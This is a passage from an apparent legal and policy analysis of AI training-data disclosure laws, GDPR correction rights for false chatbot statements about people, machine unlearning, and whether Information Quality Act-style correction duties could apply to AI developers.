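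He then chose *Central Hudson* over the more lenient *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court had seldom applied *Zauderer* outside cases of misleading advertising. He thought it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he did not rule that AB 2013 was constitutional. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", and that further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use in important decisions.

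The summaries published so far could supply some of that evidence. If OpenAI's five paragraphs are enough to comply, xAI can ask what consumers gain from them. If California demands more, xAI can argue more strongly that the law forces it to reveal secrets. Sokhansanj similarly notes that the trade secret claim would be much weaker if the Attorney General accepted OpenAI's summary as sufficient. The law is therefore easiest to defend in court if the state requires very little disclosure.

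On appeal, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California with a coalition of 28 scholars and groups, compared the summaries to ingredient labels and urged the court to apply *Zauderer*. It pointed out that a drug company has no commercial reason to publish side effects either. The Knight Institute also argued for a relaxed test in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), although it is a free speech organization.

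The most difficult precedent for California is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling against part of a state law on social media. That law required companies to report whether and how they moderated categories of speech chosen by the state, and the court held that this forced them to express opinions on disputed subjects. AB 2013 mostly requires developers to disclose plain facts, such as dates and sizes. But they must also explain how their datasets further the system's purpose and why they cleaned them, which comes closer to opinion.

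Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that there is "no controversy around why developers clean data", but a developer that removes text it considers hateful or politically slanted has a contested reason for doing so. The developer still writes its own explanation and can keep it general, whereas the social media law made companies address categories that the state had written.

### The appeal

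A Ninth Circuit panel heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair because the law's list of topics is open-ended. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and developers still had to publish summaries. The panel is deciding only whether to grant the injunction, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until it rules.

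xAI had weakened its own position by then. In its September reply brief, it argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. Yet it had already issued xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) in July to comply with EU law. It could answer that the European summary gives little away. An updated version, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5*, describes some of its private data with the phrase "partnered with third parties to access data spanning a diverse set of domains". OpenAI uses the same words in its summary for GPT-6 Astra. If phrases like that are acceptable in Europe, though, xAI will find it harder to explain why California's shorter list threatens its secrets.

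Another ruling that month suggests the Ninth Circuit may block some parts of a disclosure law and leave others in force. The court allowed California to require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A similar ruling on AB 2013 could leave its factual topics in force and remove the two about purpose.

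Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, written by supporters of AB 2013, warns that a broad win for xAI would become a "roadmap" for challenging other transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 is less vulnerable to a trade-secret challenge because it lets developers redact trade secrets.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so unless Congress overrides AB 2013, federal lawyers who challenge it as compelled speech will need much the same arguments as xAI.

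### Why a quality duty would be harder to defend

xAI also argued that California was trying to influence what Grok says by targeting the data behind it. Bernal rejected this because nothing in AB 2013 restricts what a developer may train on. A law requiring accurate or unbiased training data would lose that defense. Its purpose would be to change the data and, through the data, the model's answers, and officials would have to decide what was accurate or unbiased.

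Requiring accuracy would not avoid the problem. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that the Constitution does not protect false statements. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not interfere merely to produce a better balance of views. A developer could argue that choosing training text is similar. The analogy is imperfect because readers see the posts a platform selects but never see a training corpus. The Supreme Court has not decided whether choosing training text is protected expression.

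A law requiring developers to filter knowledge of biological weapons out of training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, could also be hard to defend in court. It would single out a subject, which often leads courts to apply strict scrutiny. Preventing biological attacks is about as compelling an interest as a state could have, but the state would also have to show that its filter was narrow enough. That would be difficult with a word list as imprecise as the researchers'.

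Narrower quality duties are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. A state could require representative data for a hiring tool under its anti-discrimination law, or reliable data for a medical device as a safety rule, because both requirements would mainly regulate what a product does to people. It could also ban training on child sexual abuse images, which the First Amendment does not protect. The Information Quality Act avoids this issue because it governs what federal agencies publish, and the government can set standards for its own speech.

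### When nobody knows where the data came from

A disclosure law can also require developers to disclose facts they do not have. In 2025, California legislators considered a much more demanding bill, AB 412. The introduced version, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), would have let copyright owners sue a developer that failed to give them a required notice or list of materials. Owners could have claimed $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever was greater, plus legal fees.

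The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed AB 412 as a threat to small developers. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, Mullin (2025) welcomed the bill's postponement in July 2025, when it became a two-year bill and the legislature gained until the end of August 2026 to pass it. OpenAI's copyright counsel told a legislative panel in December 2025 that lawmakers should not make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

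The practical objection has some merit. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a text or takes a photograph, and no public database contains every protected work. A developer may know a web page's address without knowing who owns the photograph on it or whether the site copied its text from a book. At $1,000 per violation, failing to identify 10,000 works could cost the developer $10 million.

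Researchers who audit datasets have shown that developers could still learn far more about their training data than they publish. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group led by Shayne Longpre, examined more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly ones used for fine-tuning. Popular hosting sites omitted the license for more than 70 percent of them, and more than half of the licenses the sites did list were wrong. The researchers recovered many of the missing licenses from the original papers and repositories. People had lost much of this information as they copied and combined datasets.

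In 2024 the group checked about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three large public collections. In a single year, website owners had placed new restrictions on AI crawlers that covered about 5 percent of the text in one collection, C4, and at least 28 percent of the text from its most important actively maintained sources. The group could measure this because the collections record where each page came from.

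These audits only partly answer the objection. They show that a developer can identify its datasets and the websites it crawled, which the EU's template already covers, but not that it could identify the owner of every work on those sites. A legislator would therefore do better to require records of datasets, domains and collection dates than a list of copyrighted works. Keeping those records from the start would also cost much less than reconstructing them years later.

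### Who uses the information

Published information changes a developer's behavior only if someone acts on it. Bernal assumed in the ruling that consumers would, but OpenAI's California summary would not help them much. A person choosing between two chatbots learns little from reading that both developers used public, licensed and synthetic data.

Rights holders have more reason to read the summaries. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok learned from her drawings. A summary may give her a source and a collection period to check, but AB 2013 does not require a searchable list of works. Its twelve topics also do not include whether the developer obtained its copies lawfully. That was the issue in three suits that two publishers and a group of authors brought over Grok in November 2026. They allege that Grok's developers used pirated books, according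 to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.

Lawsuits can produce much more detail. A copyright case required Meta to identify the magazines it had trained on, and the company listed nine issues from a period of 17 years. The judge told Meta's lawyer in September 2026 that this seemed "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Even a specific list may be incomplete, but the plaintiffs could challenge it before a judge, which readers who doubt a summary on a company's website have no procedure for doing.

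Researchers have gained the most so far. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* shows that xAI scored zero in Stanford's December 2025 transparency index for disclosing its public datasets and its web crawler. Within a year, xAI had answered the EU's questions on both subjects and named its crawler. But some of the information researchers most want is still missing. A group of them told the Ninth Circuit that undisclosed data can conceal "benchmark contamination", according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination occurs when a model has been trained on a test's questions, which makes its score misleading. A developer could answer all twelve of California's questions without mentioning such contamination.

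Regulators could learn more than a summary discloses, because they can ask for the records behind it. The AI Office now has that power over general-purpose models, and California's Attorney General can investigate suspected violations of the Unfair Competition Law. Neither can order a developer to use better data under these disclosure duties. A developer might still drop a source it would be embarrassed to name, but it has little reason to if a template accepts "general-interest sites" as an answer.

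In its European summary, OpenAI says it excludes websites that the U.S. government lists as persistent copyright infringers and respects signals from site owners who do not want their pages used for training. Both practices concern rights to the text. On quality, OpenAI says only that it filtered its data "for quality and safety", without defining either term.

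## Correcting what a trained model says about people

European law gives people the right to have wrong information about them corrected. For someone a chatbot describes wrongly, this right is more useful than a summary of training data, which does little to help. It resembles the correction right in the Information Quality Act, but it binds private companies.

The right to correction comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about any identifiable person. Under Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, a company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. Article 16 lets people demand a correction, and Article 15 lets them ask what data a company holds about them and where it came from. Authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and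 people can sue for compensation. The Information Quality Act lacks these penalties and individual rights.

### The wrong birthday

ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure, who asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. Fortune (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded the Austrian privacy group noyb. OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI also did not tell him what data it held about him or where the data came from.

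On April 29, 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that OpenAI had violated the accuracy principle and the right of access. It asked the authority to investigate, order OpenAI to comply, and impose a fine.

The Austrian authority tried to broker a settlement. OpenAI answered the access request in June, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September the authority concluded that it could not decide the case alone. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European office usually leads, and OpenAI's main European office is in Dublin. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that Ireland's Data Protection Commission sent the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The complaint was still pending in fall 2026, two years and five months after filing, according to noyb's list of cases.

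### The false murder conviction

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it correctly included his hometown and the number and sex of his children. He complained to OpenAI and received a template reply, according to noyb's *Complaint* (2025).

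On March 20, 2025, noyb took his case to the Norwegian authority, relying only on the accuracy principle. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him. It also asked for a fine.

By then ChatGPT searched the web when users asked about a person, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. *AI hallucinations* (noyb, 2025) argued that this was not enough, because false information might remain inside the model and the GDPR covers a company's internal data as well as what it shares. OpenAI also trains on users' conversations by default, so the false answer could become training data.

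noyb tried to keep the case in Norway by naming OpenAI's American company and arguing that the Dublin office mostly did sales, but the case went to Ireland. noyb still listed it as pending a year and eight months after filing.

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In May 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities said that such warnings were useful but did not satisfy the accuracy principle. No authority has yet applied that view in a final decision on either complaint.

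Ireland's Data Protection Commission did close a third case, described in its *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025). A person in the Netherlands had asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used to train its models. OpenAI said it had no index that could find a given person's data. It searched its training data for the person's email address and found nothing, but said such a search could not find every mention of them. It promised to filter their verified details out of future training. The person did not reply when the regulator asked whether they were satisfied, so the regulator treated the complaint as settled and withdrawn. The case took 19 months, and the person never learned whether the models had been trained on other information about them.

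### Why there is no record to correct

A clerk can correct a person's date of birth in a database by changing one field, and every later query will return the new date. A language model has no such field because what it learns is spread across its parameters.

A model can also give a false answer when its sources are accurate. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery. Hood had exposed the bribery. News reports had linked his name to the scandal, and the model apparently got his role wrong. The reports contained no error, so there was nothing in them to correct.

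*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI, uses birthdays to explain such errors. It predicts that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the text is correct. The number of facts that appear once gives a rough estimate of how many the model has never seen. When the model has no information about a birthday, it must still spread probability over possible dates, and a guess among 365 is nearly always wrong. Later training could teach it to say it does not know, but most tests give no credit for that answer, so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing.

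Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* similarly describes these answers as new content rather than copies of bad training data. That raises the prior legal question of whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data at all. The answer may depend on whether the statement reads as fact or fiction. Holmen has a good argument that the story about him counts, since ChatGPT presented it as fact and included true details that identified him.

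When a false source does exist, deleting it changes only the next model, because the current one has already learned from it.

### What a company can change

The surest remedy is to remove the relevant documents and retrain the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so a company could not retrain for each request. It can instead collect requests and apply them to its next model, as OpenAI promised the Dutch complainant. But retraining would not reliably help Hood or Holmen, because a new model could make the same kind of mistake.

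Machine unlearning tries to remove information from a finished model without starting again. A common method continues training with a modified goal, to minimize

L(keep) − λL(forget),

where each L is the model's prediction error on a set of text and λ sets the balance between them. Training therefore makes the model worse at predicting the text it should forget while keeping it good at everything else.

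Unlearning often does not last. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve general performance retained 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. The figure rose to 83 percent after the researchers compressed the models by storing each parameter in four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding often erased the change. Che and colleagues found the same year that 16 steps of further fine-tuning could undo leading methods. For a person seeking a correction, the company itself is a greater risk than attackers, because it may restore the information by compressing or fine-tuning its model for unrelated reasons.

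More durable unlearning takes a lot of computing power. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues applied an unlearning method to a model, damaged a copy of the unlearned model with random noise, and then trained the copy to imitate the undamaged version. In their tests on small models, the result resisted relearning about as well as a model retrained on filtered data, but it took 60 to 80 percent as much computing power as retraining. At that rate, unlearning in a model that cost $100 million to train would cost at least $60 million. The experiments removed whole skills or subjects, and removing one false sentence about one person might be easier or harder.

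OpenAI told Canadian regulators that "untraining" a model to remove a person's information was not currently feasible, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The research mostly supports this claim, though OpenAI has an interest in making it.

When someone asks OpenAI for a correction, the company first checks that the information relates to that person, and then whether the model gives the false answer. It may then try to fine-tune the model. This is risky, because models that Mayne and colleagues trained on explicit denials of a claim often came to treat the claim as true. If fine-tuning does not work, OpenAI puts the person's name or other details on a blocklist, and software stops ChatGPT from answering prompts or displaying answers that contain them.

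A blocklist works quickly and doesn't change the model, but it is crude. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped when it was about to write "Brian Hood". This kept it from repeating the false story about the mayor, but also from telling the true one, in which he exposed a crime, and from naming anyone else called Brian Hood. OpenAI has since built a filter that can block a single detail about a public figure, though it does not supply the correct information. The company could now hide Schrems's false birthday without hiding everything else about him, which it said in 2024 it could not do.

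OpenAI told regulators that, after a correction request, it can prompt the model to search the web for current information whenever someone asks about that person. This comes closest to editing a record, because someone can correct a web page and the model can use the new version in its next answer. It works less well for private individuals, who may have no accurate page about them. Search can also introduce errors. In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web, said the German court reporter Martin Bernklau had committed crimes whose trials he had covered.

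The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 said about them. They accepted that it might be almost impossible to guarantee that a false statement would never return, because the models' answers do not come from a database of facts. They objected mainly that OpenAI did nothing if it could not match the information to the person asking, which often happens with common names. The federal commissioner accepted the search method, together with better filtering of training data, as adequate for the future. Regulators in Alberta and British Columbia were less satisfied, because OpenAI had collected the underlying data without consent and could not get consent afterwards.

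The investigation also produced evidence about accuracy in general, which an individual complaint could not. OpenAI had never measured how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right about people. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that when OpenAI later tested other models on facts about individuals, without web access, their accuracy ranged from 15.5 to 70 percent and averaged 41 percent. OpenAI tested a GPT-5 model differently, by asking it for biographies, and reported hallucination rates of 3.7 percent without web search and 1.0 percent with it. Models have clearly improved, but the biographies were of notable people, so the test provides little evidence of how a model would describe someone like Holmen.

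### How credit reporting law handles errors

American credit bureaus collect records of people's loans and payments and sell reports to lenders, employers and landlords. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires them to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". To prove a violation, a consumer must show both that a report contained a mistake and that the bureau's procedures were unreasonable. Courts can therefore ask how the bureau matched records to people and what it did after earlier complaints.

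A consumer can dispute an entry in a credit report free of charge. The credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate and must notify the lender or other company that supplied the information, which must also investigate. If the entry turns out to be wrong, or nobody can verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it. Under the Information Quality Act, by contrast, an agency can leave disputed information in place if it finds the requester's case unpersuasive.

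Consumers can also sue a bureau for their losses if it was negligent. If it broke the law willfully, they can claim between $100 and $1,000 each without proving a financial loss, and a court can add punitive damages. A bureau that makes the same mistake about thousands of people could therefore owe a very large sum.

Errors in credit reports are still common. The Federal Trade Commission, which then enforced much of the law, published the most careful study in 2013. It helped 1,001 consumers check their reports from the three main bureaus. About 26 percent found at least one error that might affect their credit, and 21 percent got a report changed after disputing it. Credit scores changed as a result for 13 percent of all participants, and about 5 percent moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. In 2015 the Commission went back to 121 people whose disputes had not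 been fully resolved, and nearly 70 percent still believed some of the information was wrong. Consumer Reports found errors for 34 percent of nearly 6,000 volunteers in 2021, though people who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer.

These figures show that the dispute process fixes many errors, since about four in five people who filed a dispute in the 2013 study got some change. They do not show how accurate the reports would be without the law. In the Government Accountability Office's two audits, about 30 percent of requests under the Information Quality Act led to a full or partial correction. The comparison is rough, because a late payment is easier to check than a scientific method. The credit law works largely because its disputes are easier to check. A credit report is about a named person, each entry has a known supplier, and a bank statement can often settle the dispute.

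A chatbot's answer can also be about a named person, but there is no entry or supplier behind it to check. The credit law probably does not cover general chatbots, because it applies to companies that assemble information about consumers for others to use in decisions such as lending and hiring. Quebec similarly limits its accuracy rule to information used in a decision about the person. Its regulator made no accuracy finding against OpenAI because it had no evidence that ChatGPT had made such decisions.

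### The limit set by *TransUnion v. Ramirez*

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer refused to sell to him because his TransUnion credit report said his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people Americans may not do business with. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, not dates of birth, although a federal appeals court had ruled against it over the same product in 2010.

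Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried such an alert. A jury awarded each of them about $7,300, or more than $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that most of the class members had no right to sue in federal court. During the period covered by the case, TransUnion had sent businesses reports containing the false alert about 1,853 of them. The Court found that these people had suffered a concrete harm, which it compared to defamation. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but nobody had shown that a business received it. The Court compared this to writing an insulting letter and leaving it in a desk drawer.

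Congress had given all 8,185 people a right to reasonable procedures and set a sum they could claim, but most of them still lacked standing in federal court. Groups that sued under the Information Quality Act lost partly because it created no right to accurate information. After *Ramirez*, that right alone would not give them standing either. State courts can apply looser standing rules, and the credit law lets consumers sue there.

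The ruling also conflicts with noyb's theory of the Holmen case. The group argues that false data inside a model breaks the law even if the company hides it from users, while the Supreme Court held that false data inside a company's files does no concrete harm until someone else receives it. Holmen saw the murder story himself, and his complaint describes the harm that would follow if the story reached people in his community. An American federal court would probably ask him to show that it had reached someone else. TransUnion's reports to businesses could be counted from its records, but Holmen has no way to find out whether ChatGPT produced the same story for anyone else.

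Americans can sue a chatbot's developer for defamation, but the plaintiff lost the first such case to reach judgment. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. The journalist soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, finding that Walters had suffered no damages and that OpenAI had not been negligent. The judge also held that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors. European authorities had said a year earlier that such warnings did not satisfy the accuracy principle.

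## Applying the Act, or a copy of it, to AI

The Information Quality Act already covers some AI output. OMB's guidelines apply to facts and data in any medium, whoever or whatever produced them. If an agency publishes a chatbot's mistake, an affected person can ask for a correction. The agency could not easily blame a supplier. EPA's guidelines, for example, as the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness (2012) quotes them, may apply to outside information that EPA "adopts, endorses or uses".

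### A federal report with invented studies

On May 22, 2025, a presidential commission chaired by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. released its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The report cited more than 500 sources, and Kennedy said it rested on "gold-standard" science. A week later NOTUS, a nonprofit news outlet, found that seven of the sources did not appear to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, was surprised to learn that the report listed her as first author of one of them, according to Undark's reprint of the story, *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025).

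FABBS's *The Make America Healthy Again Commission Releases Assessment of Children's Health* (2025) points out that several web links in the Commission's report contained "oaicite", a marker of OpenAI content. This strongly suggests that someone used a chatbot for at least some of the references.

The White House started replacing the citations within hours of the story, and new errors appeared, according to *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* (Dyer, 2025). The White House noted the first changes, but later versions carried no correction notes, according to Law360's *MAHA Report's Fake Citations A Red Flag For Experts*. A citation on school recess now has the right authors and journal, but NOTUS found that the study still does not support the report's claim. The commission also dropped some figures on asthma drugs after the doctor it had cited called them an "overgeneralization"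 of his research, according to PolitiFact's *MAHA report AI fake citations*.

House Democrats sent Kennedy at least two letters in June. Lynch (2025) asked for a list of every AI program the department used, and the House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025) asked how the errors had happened. But there appears to be no public record of a request for correction under the Act. According to the National Law Review, the report named atrazine, glyphosate and chlorpyrifos as risks, so pesticide makers had an obvious reason to file one.

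Requesters may have seen little point in filing, because an agency has 120 days to answer and the press got the worst errors changed in a day. A requester would also have had to show that the Act applied, since a presidential commission wrote the report and the White House published it. The health department could reasonably count as a sponsor, but it could have disputed that for months. The procedure might still have been useful for the recess study, because the department would have had to defend the citation in writing, which a reporter cannot make it do.

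### Federal data that developers train on

Developers like federal datasets because they are large, free and mostly outside copyright. People also trust these datasets, sometimes too much. Janet Freilich's *Government Misinformation Platforms* (2024) shows that agencies often collect information from private companies and publish it unchecked.

*When authoritative sources hold onto bad data* (Freilich, 2023) argues that government databases need a way to retract information, as journals do. One of its examples is Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist who fabricated data on cloned human embryos. The journal *Science* retracted his paper, but the U.S. patent office granted him a patent on the work in 2014. A developer that trained a model on patents would collect Hwang's claims without the retraction. The Act might not help, because OMB's definition of dissemination excludes public filings,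 and the office could say that a patent application is one.

Even a successful request corrects only the agency's copy. A developer that downloaded the dataset before the correction still has the old figures, and the Act does not require the agency to notify anyone who has them.

Congress has considered making federal data easier to train on. H.R. 9341, the *AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act* (2026), would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidelines for agencies that prepare datasets for AI training. The guidelines would cover formatting, labels, documentation, updates, automated access, and ways to judge whether a dataset is suitable. NIST could also run up to two pilot programs at a time, each lasting up to a year, to develop ways of checking whether a dataset follows the guidelines. It could not move money from its other work to pay for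 the guidelines or the pilots.

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9341 by 29 votes to 0, after adding a requirement that the guidelines fit with privacy law. Its supporters include a technology trade association and Scale AI, which prepares training data, according to the committee's summary. A Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Ready Data Act* (2026), is stricter. Under it, the White House science office would have agencies implement NIST's standards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government to Ready Data for AI Firms in Bipartisan Senate Bill* (2026).

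H.R. 9341 is mainly about whether software can use the data. A register of factories could have tidy columns and full documentation but wrong pollution figures. The bill contains no right to correction, though the Act's correction procedure would still apply to data an agency disseminates. Good documentation might improve that procedure, since a requester could see where a figure came from and a developer could see when it changed.

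### AI that agencies use internally

The Act doesn't reach data that an agency uses but never publishes. According to GAO, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, and 65 of them were either too sensitive to list publicly or exempt as research. In September 2026 the IRS's inspector general reported on five uses. One had documents describing how staff tested the data, and the other four had no testing documents, according to *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026).

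IRS managers said they had checked the data but had not made documenting the checks a priority. They may well be right, but without a record, an outsider cannot tell whether the checks were careful or even happened, and a later manager cannot repeat them. The agency accepted the inspector general's recommendation to standardize and document its checks. A taxpayer could not have used the Act to force this change, because the agency had not disseminated any information.

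Outsiders have trouble getting even the records that exist. OMB requires agencies to assess the impact of AI tools that serve as a main basis for significant decisions about health, safety or rights. PEER, the group behind the Florida panther request, asked EPA for records of its AI use in chemical assessments. EPA withheld its impact assessments on the grounds that they were part of its internal deliberations, and said it had no records in 13 other categories, according to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

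Courts may address some of this through ordinary administrative law. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether commenters support a proposed rule. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) summarizes a warning from former officials that judges could overturn rules made with such tools, because agencies must give reasons for their decisions and nobody can fully explain how the software reached its conclusions.

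The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness wants to build the Act into the government's AI work. It promotes a plan by Michael Stumborg, a scientist at the Center for Naval Analyses, who would extend the Act's quality rules to all federal data, published or not. Stumborg also wants binding, measurable definitions of utility, objectivity and integrity, which could vary by agency where necessary. H.R. 6329 would make a smaller extension, covering influential information that agencies rely on when they make rules.

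Stumborg's plan would at least have covered the IRS data. Measurement works for some of that data, since an auditor can count the tax records that lack an income figure, but it works much less well for a disputed estimate of panther numbers. The Center concedes that OMB's regulatory office has too few staff to lead the measuring, and suggests that bodies such as the National Science Foundation start it before Congress legislates.

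### A herbicide group and an AI developer

Regulating private training data would require a new law. If Congress copied the Act's two sentences, developers of general-purpose models would have to ensure the quality and objectivity of their training data, and affected persons could seek and obtain correction. A trade group for the makers of a herbicide could then ask a developer to remove, or give less weight to, 3,000 web pages that say the herbicide causes cancer, claiming that the pages overstate the hazard.

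The group might be right. If most of the pages repeat one press release about one experiment on rats, training on all 3,000 could make a chatbot far more confident than the evidence justifies.

**Who is affected?** The Act never defines an affected person, and Stumborg wants Congress to add a definition. The herbicide's makers could lose sales, so they have a good claim to be affected. But farmers who spray it, people who live beside the fields and anyone who asks a chatbot about the herbicide have claims too, and some of them would want the pages kept. The group would also have to find out whether the developer used the pages. OpenAI's European summary lists only types of websites, so the group would probably have to search for the pages in Common Crawl and guess from the results whether OpenAI used them.

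**What standard applies?** OMB's presumption that peer-reviewed results are objective works better for a study than for a web page about one. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, while EPA has concluded that it is not likely to cause cancer in people. The WHO agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, and EPA asks whether it is likely to at the doses people encounter. A page that correctly reports either finding is accurate. If the group persuaded the developer to count only validated studies, it would be making the atrazine petitioners' argument.

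Unlike an agency that publishes a report, a developer does not endorse the pages it trains on. It may need some false pages to teach a model what people wrongly believe. A law that faithfully copied OMB's guidelines would cover almost nothing unless it treated training on a page as a "use" of that page.

The developer would decide each request, and appeals would go to a different office in the same company. This would work differently from an appeal inside EPA, whose scientists had written the atrazine assessment and had reasons to defend it. The developer did not write the web pages and probably doesn't care about them, and the people who wrote them would not know about the request.

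Copyright law gives some idea of how AI developers might respond to complaints under such a law. American websites usually take material down when a rights holder complains, because this protects them from being sued. In 2016, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield found that nearly 30 percent of the automated complaints they studied were questionable. Copyright law at least lets the person who posted the material contest its removal.

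Removing pages from the next model's training data takes almost no effort, but deciding whether the group is right takes a lot. If a toxicologist spent ten minutes on each page, 3,000 pages would take 500 hours, or about twelve weeks of full-time work. In an afternoon, a programmer could delete every page containing both the herbicide's name and the word "cancer", but that would also delete EPA's explanation of why it considers the herbicide safe.

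Reweighting is gentler. Training reduces the total error Σ *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ, where *L*ᵢ is the model's error on page *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight the developer gives that page. If the corpus also has 600 pages saying that the herbicide is safe, giving the other 3,000 a weight of 0.2 would make the two sets count equally. But equal weight is right only if the evidence is evenly balanced, and the developer could not tell from the law's two sentences whether it is.

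Correcting the finished model is harder, because unlearning is unreliable and retraining costs too much for one complaint. The developer could instruct the chatbot to mention that regulators disagree. That would probably help the group more than deleting pages, but this law would not require a change to the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot can search the web, it may also find the same 3,000 pages and repeat them.

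Nobody outside the company reviews a refusal. The Administrative Procedure Act covers agencies, so the group could not bring even the claims that failed against agencies against the developer. The Federal Trade Commission could act if the developer publicly promised to follow a correction procedure and then did not, but it would be enforcing the promise, not deciding whether the pages were wrong.

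The developer would most likely refuse to change the current model but make a vague promise about the next one. A developer that wanted to avoid a dispute might also make the deletion, and the public would never hear of it.

### Changing one feature of the law

If Congress let the group sue, the group would file more requests and the developer would take them more seriously. At a 2019 panel on Bakst's *Strengthening the Information Quality Act to Improve Federally Disseminated Public Health Information* (2019), law professor James O'Reilly compared about 24,000 freedom-of-information cases with 12 decisions under the Act and concluded that the Act has "no stinger". Part of that gap comes from volume, since agencies receive more than a million freedom-of-information requests a year, but the right to sue surely explains some of it.

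Daren Bakst, then of the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues in an article with the same title (2020) that the Act lets the public act as a check on government misinformation. A court would make that check stronger. A court would help less against a developer, because the group would have to show that particular pages had caused the chatbot's answers and that those answers had cost the group sales. No method can yet show that particular pages caused an answer when the pretraining corpus is large. The developer could also raise a First Amendment defense. The group might therefore seldom win, but a threat to sue could be enough to make a small developer delete the pages, though a large one could afford to fight.

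If a regulator decided disputes instead, it could employ toxicologists, notify the pages' authors, hear from farmworkers and demand the developer's records. The developer has little reason to do any of this. The regulator could also settle the question for all developers at once. Herbicide makers would then gain more from a favorable decision and have only one office to persuade, and a mistake would do more harm because it would reach every chatbot.

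A regulator told only to ensure "quality" could also claim powers its statute doesn't mention. McGarity and Shapiro complain that OMB found authority to require extensive peer review in an Act that never mentions it. It is also not obvious that one regulator should apply one rule. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Misinformation Shared by the Government*, a review of Freilich's work, Nicholson Price (2023) asks whether EPA should treat misinformation differently than the Food and Drug Administration does, and leaves the question open.

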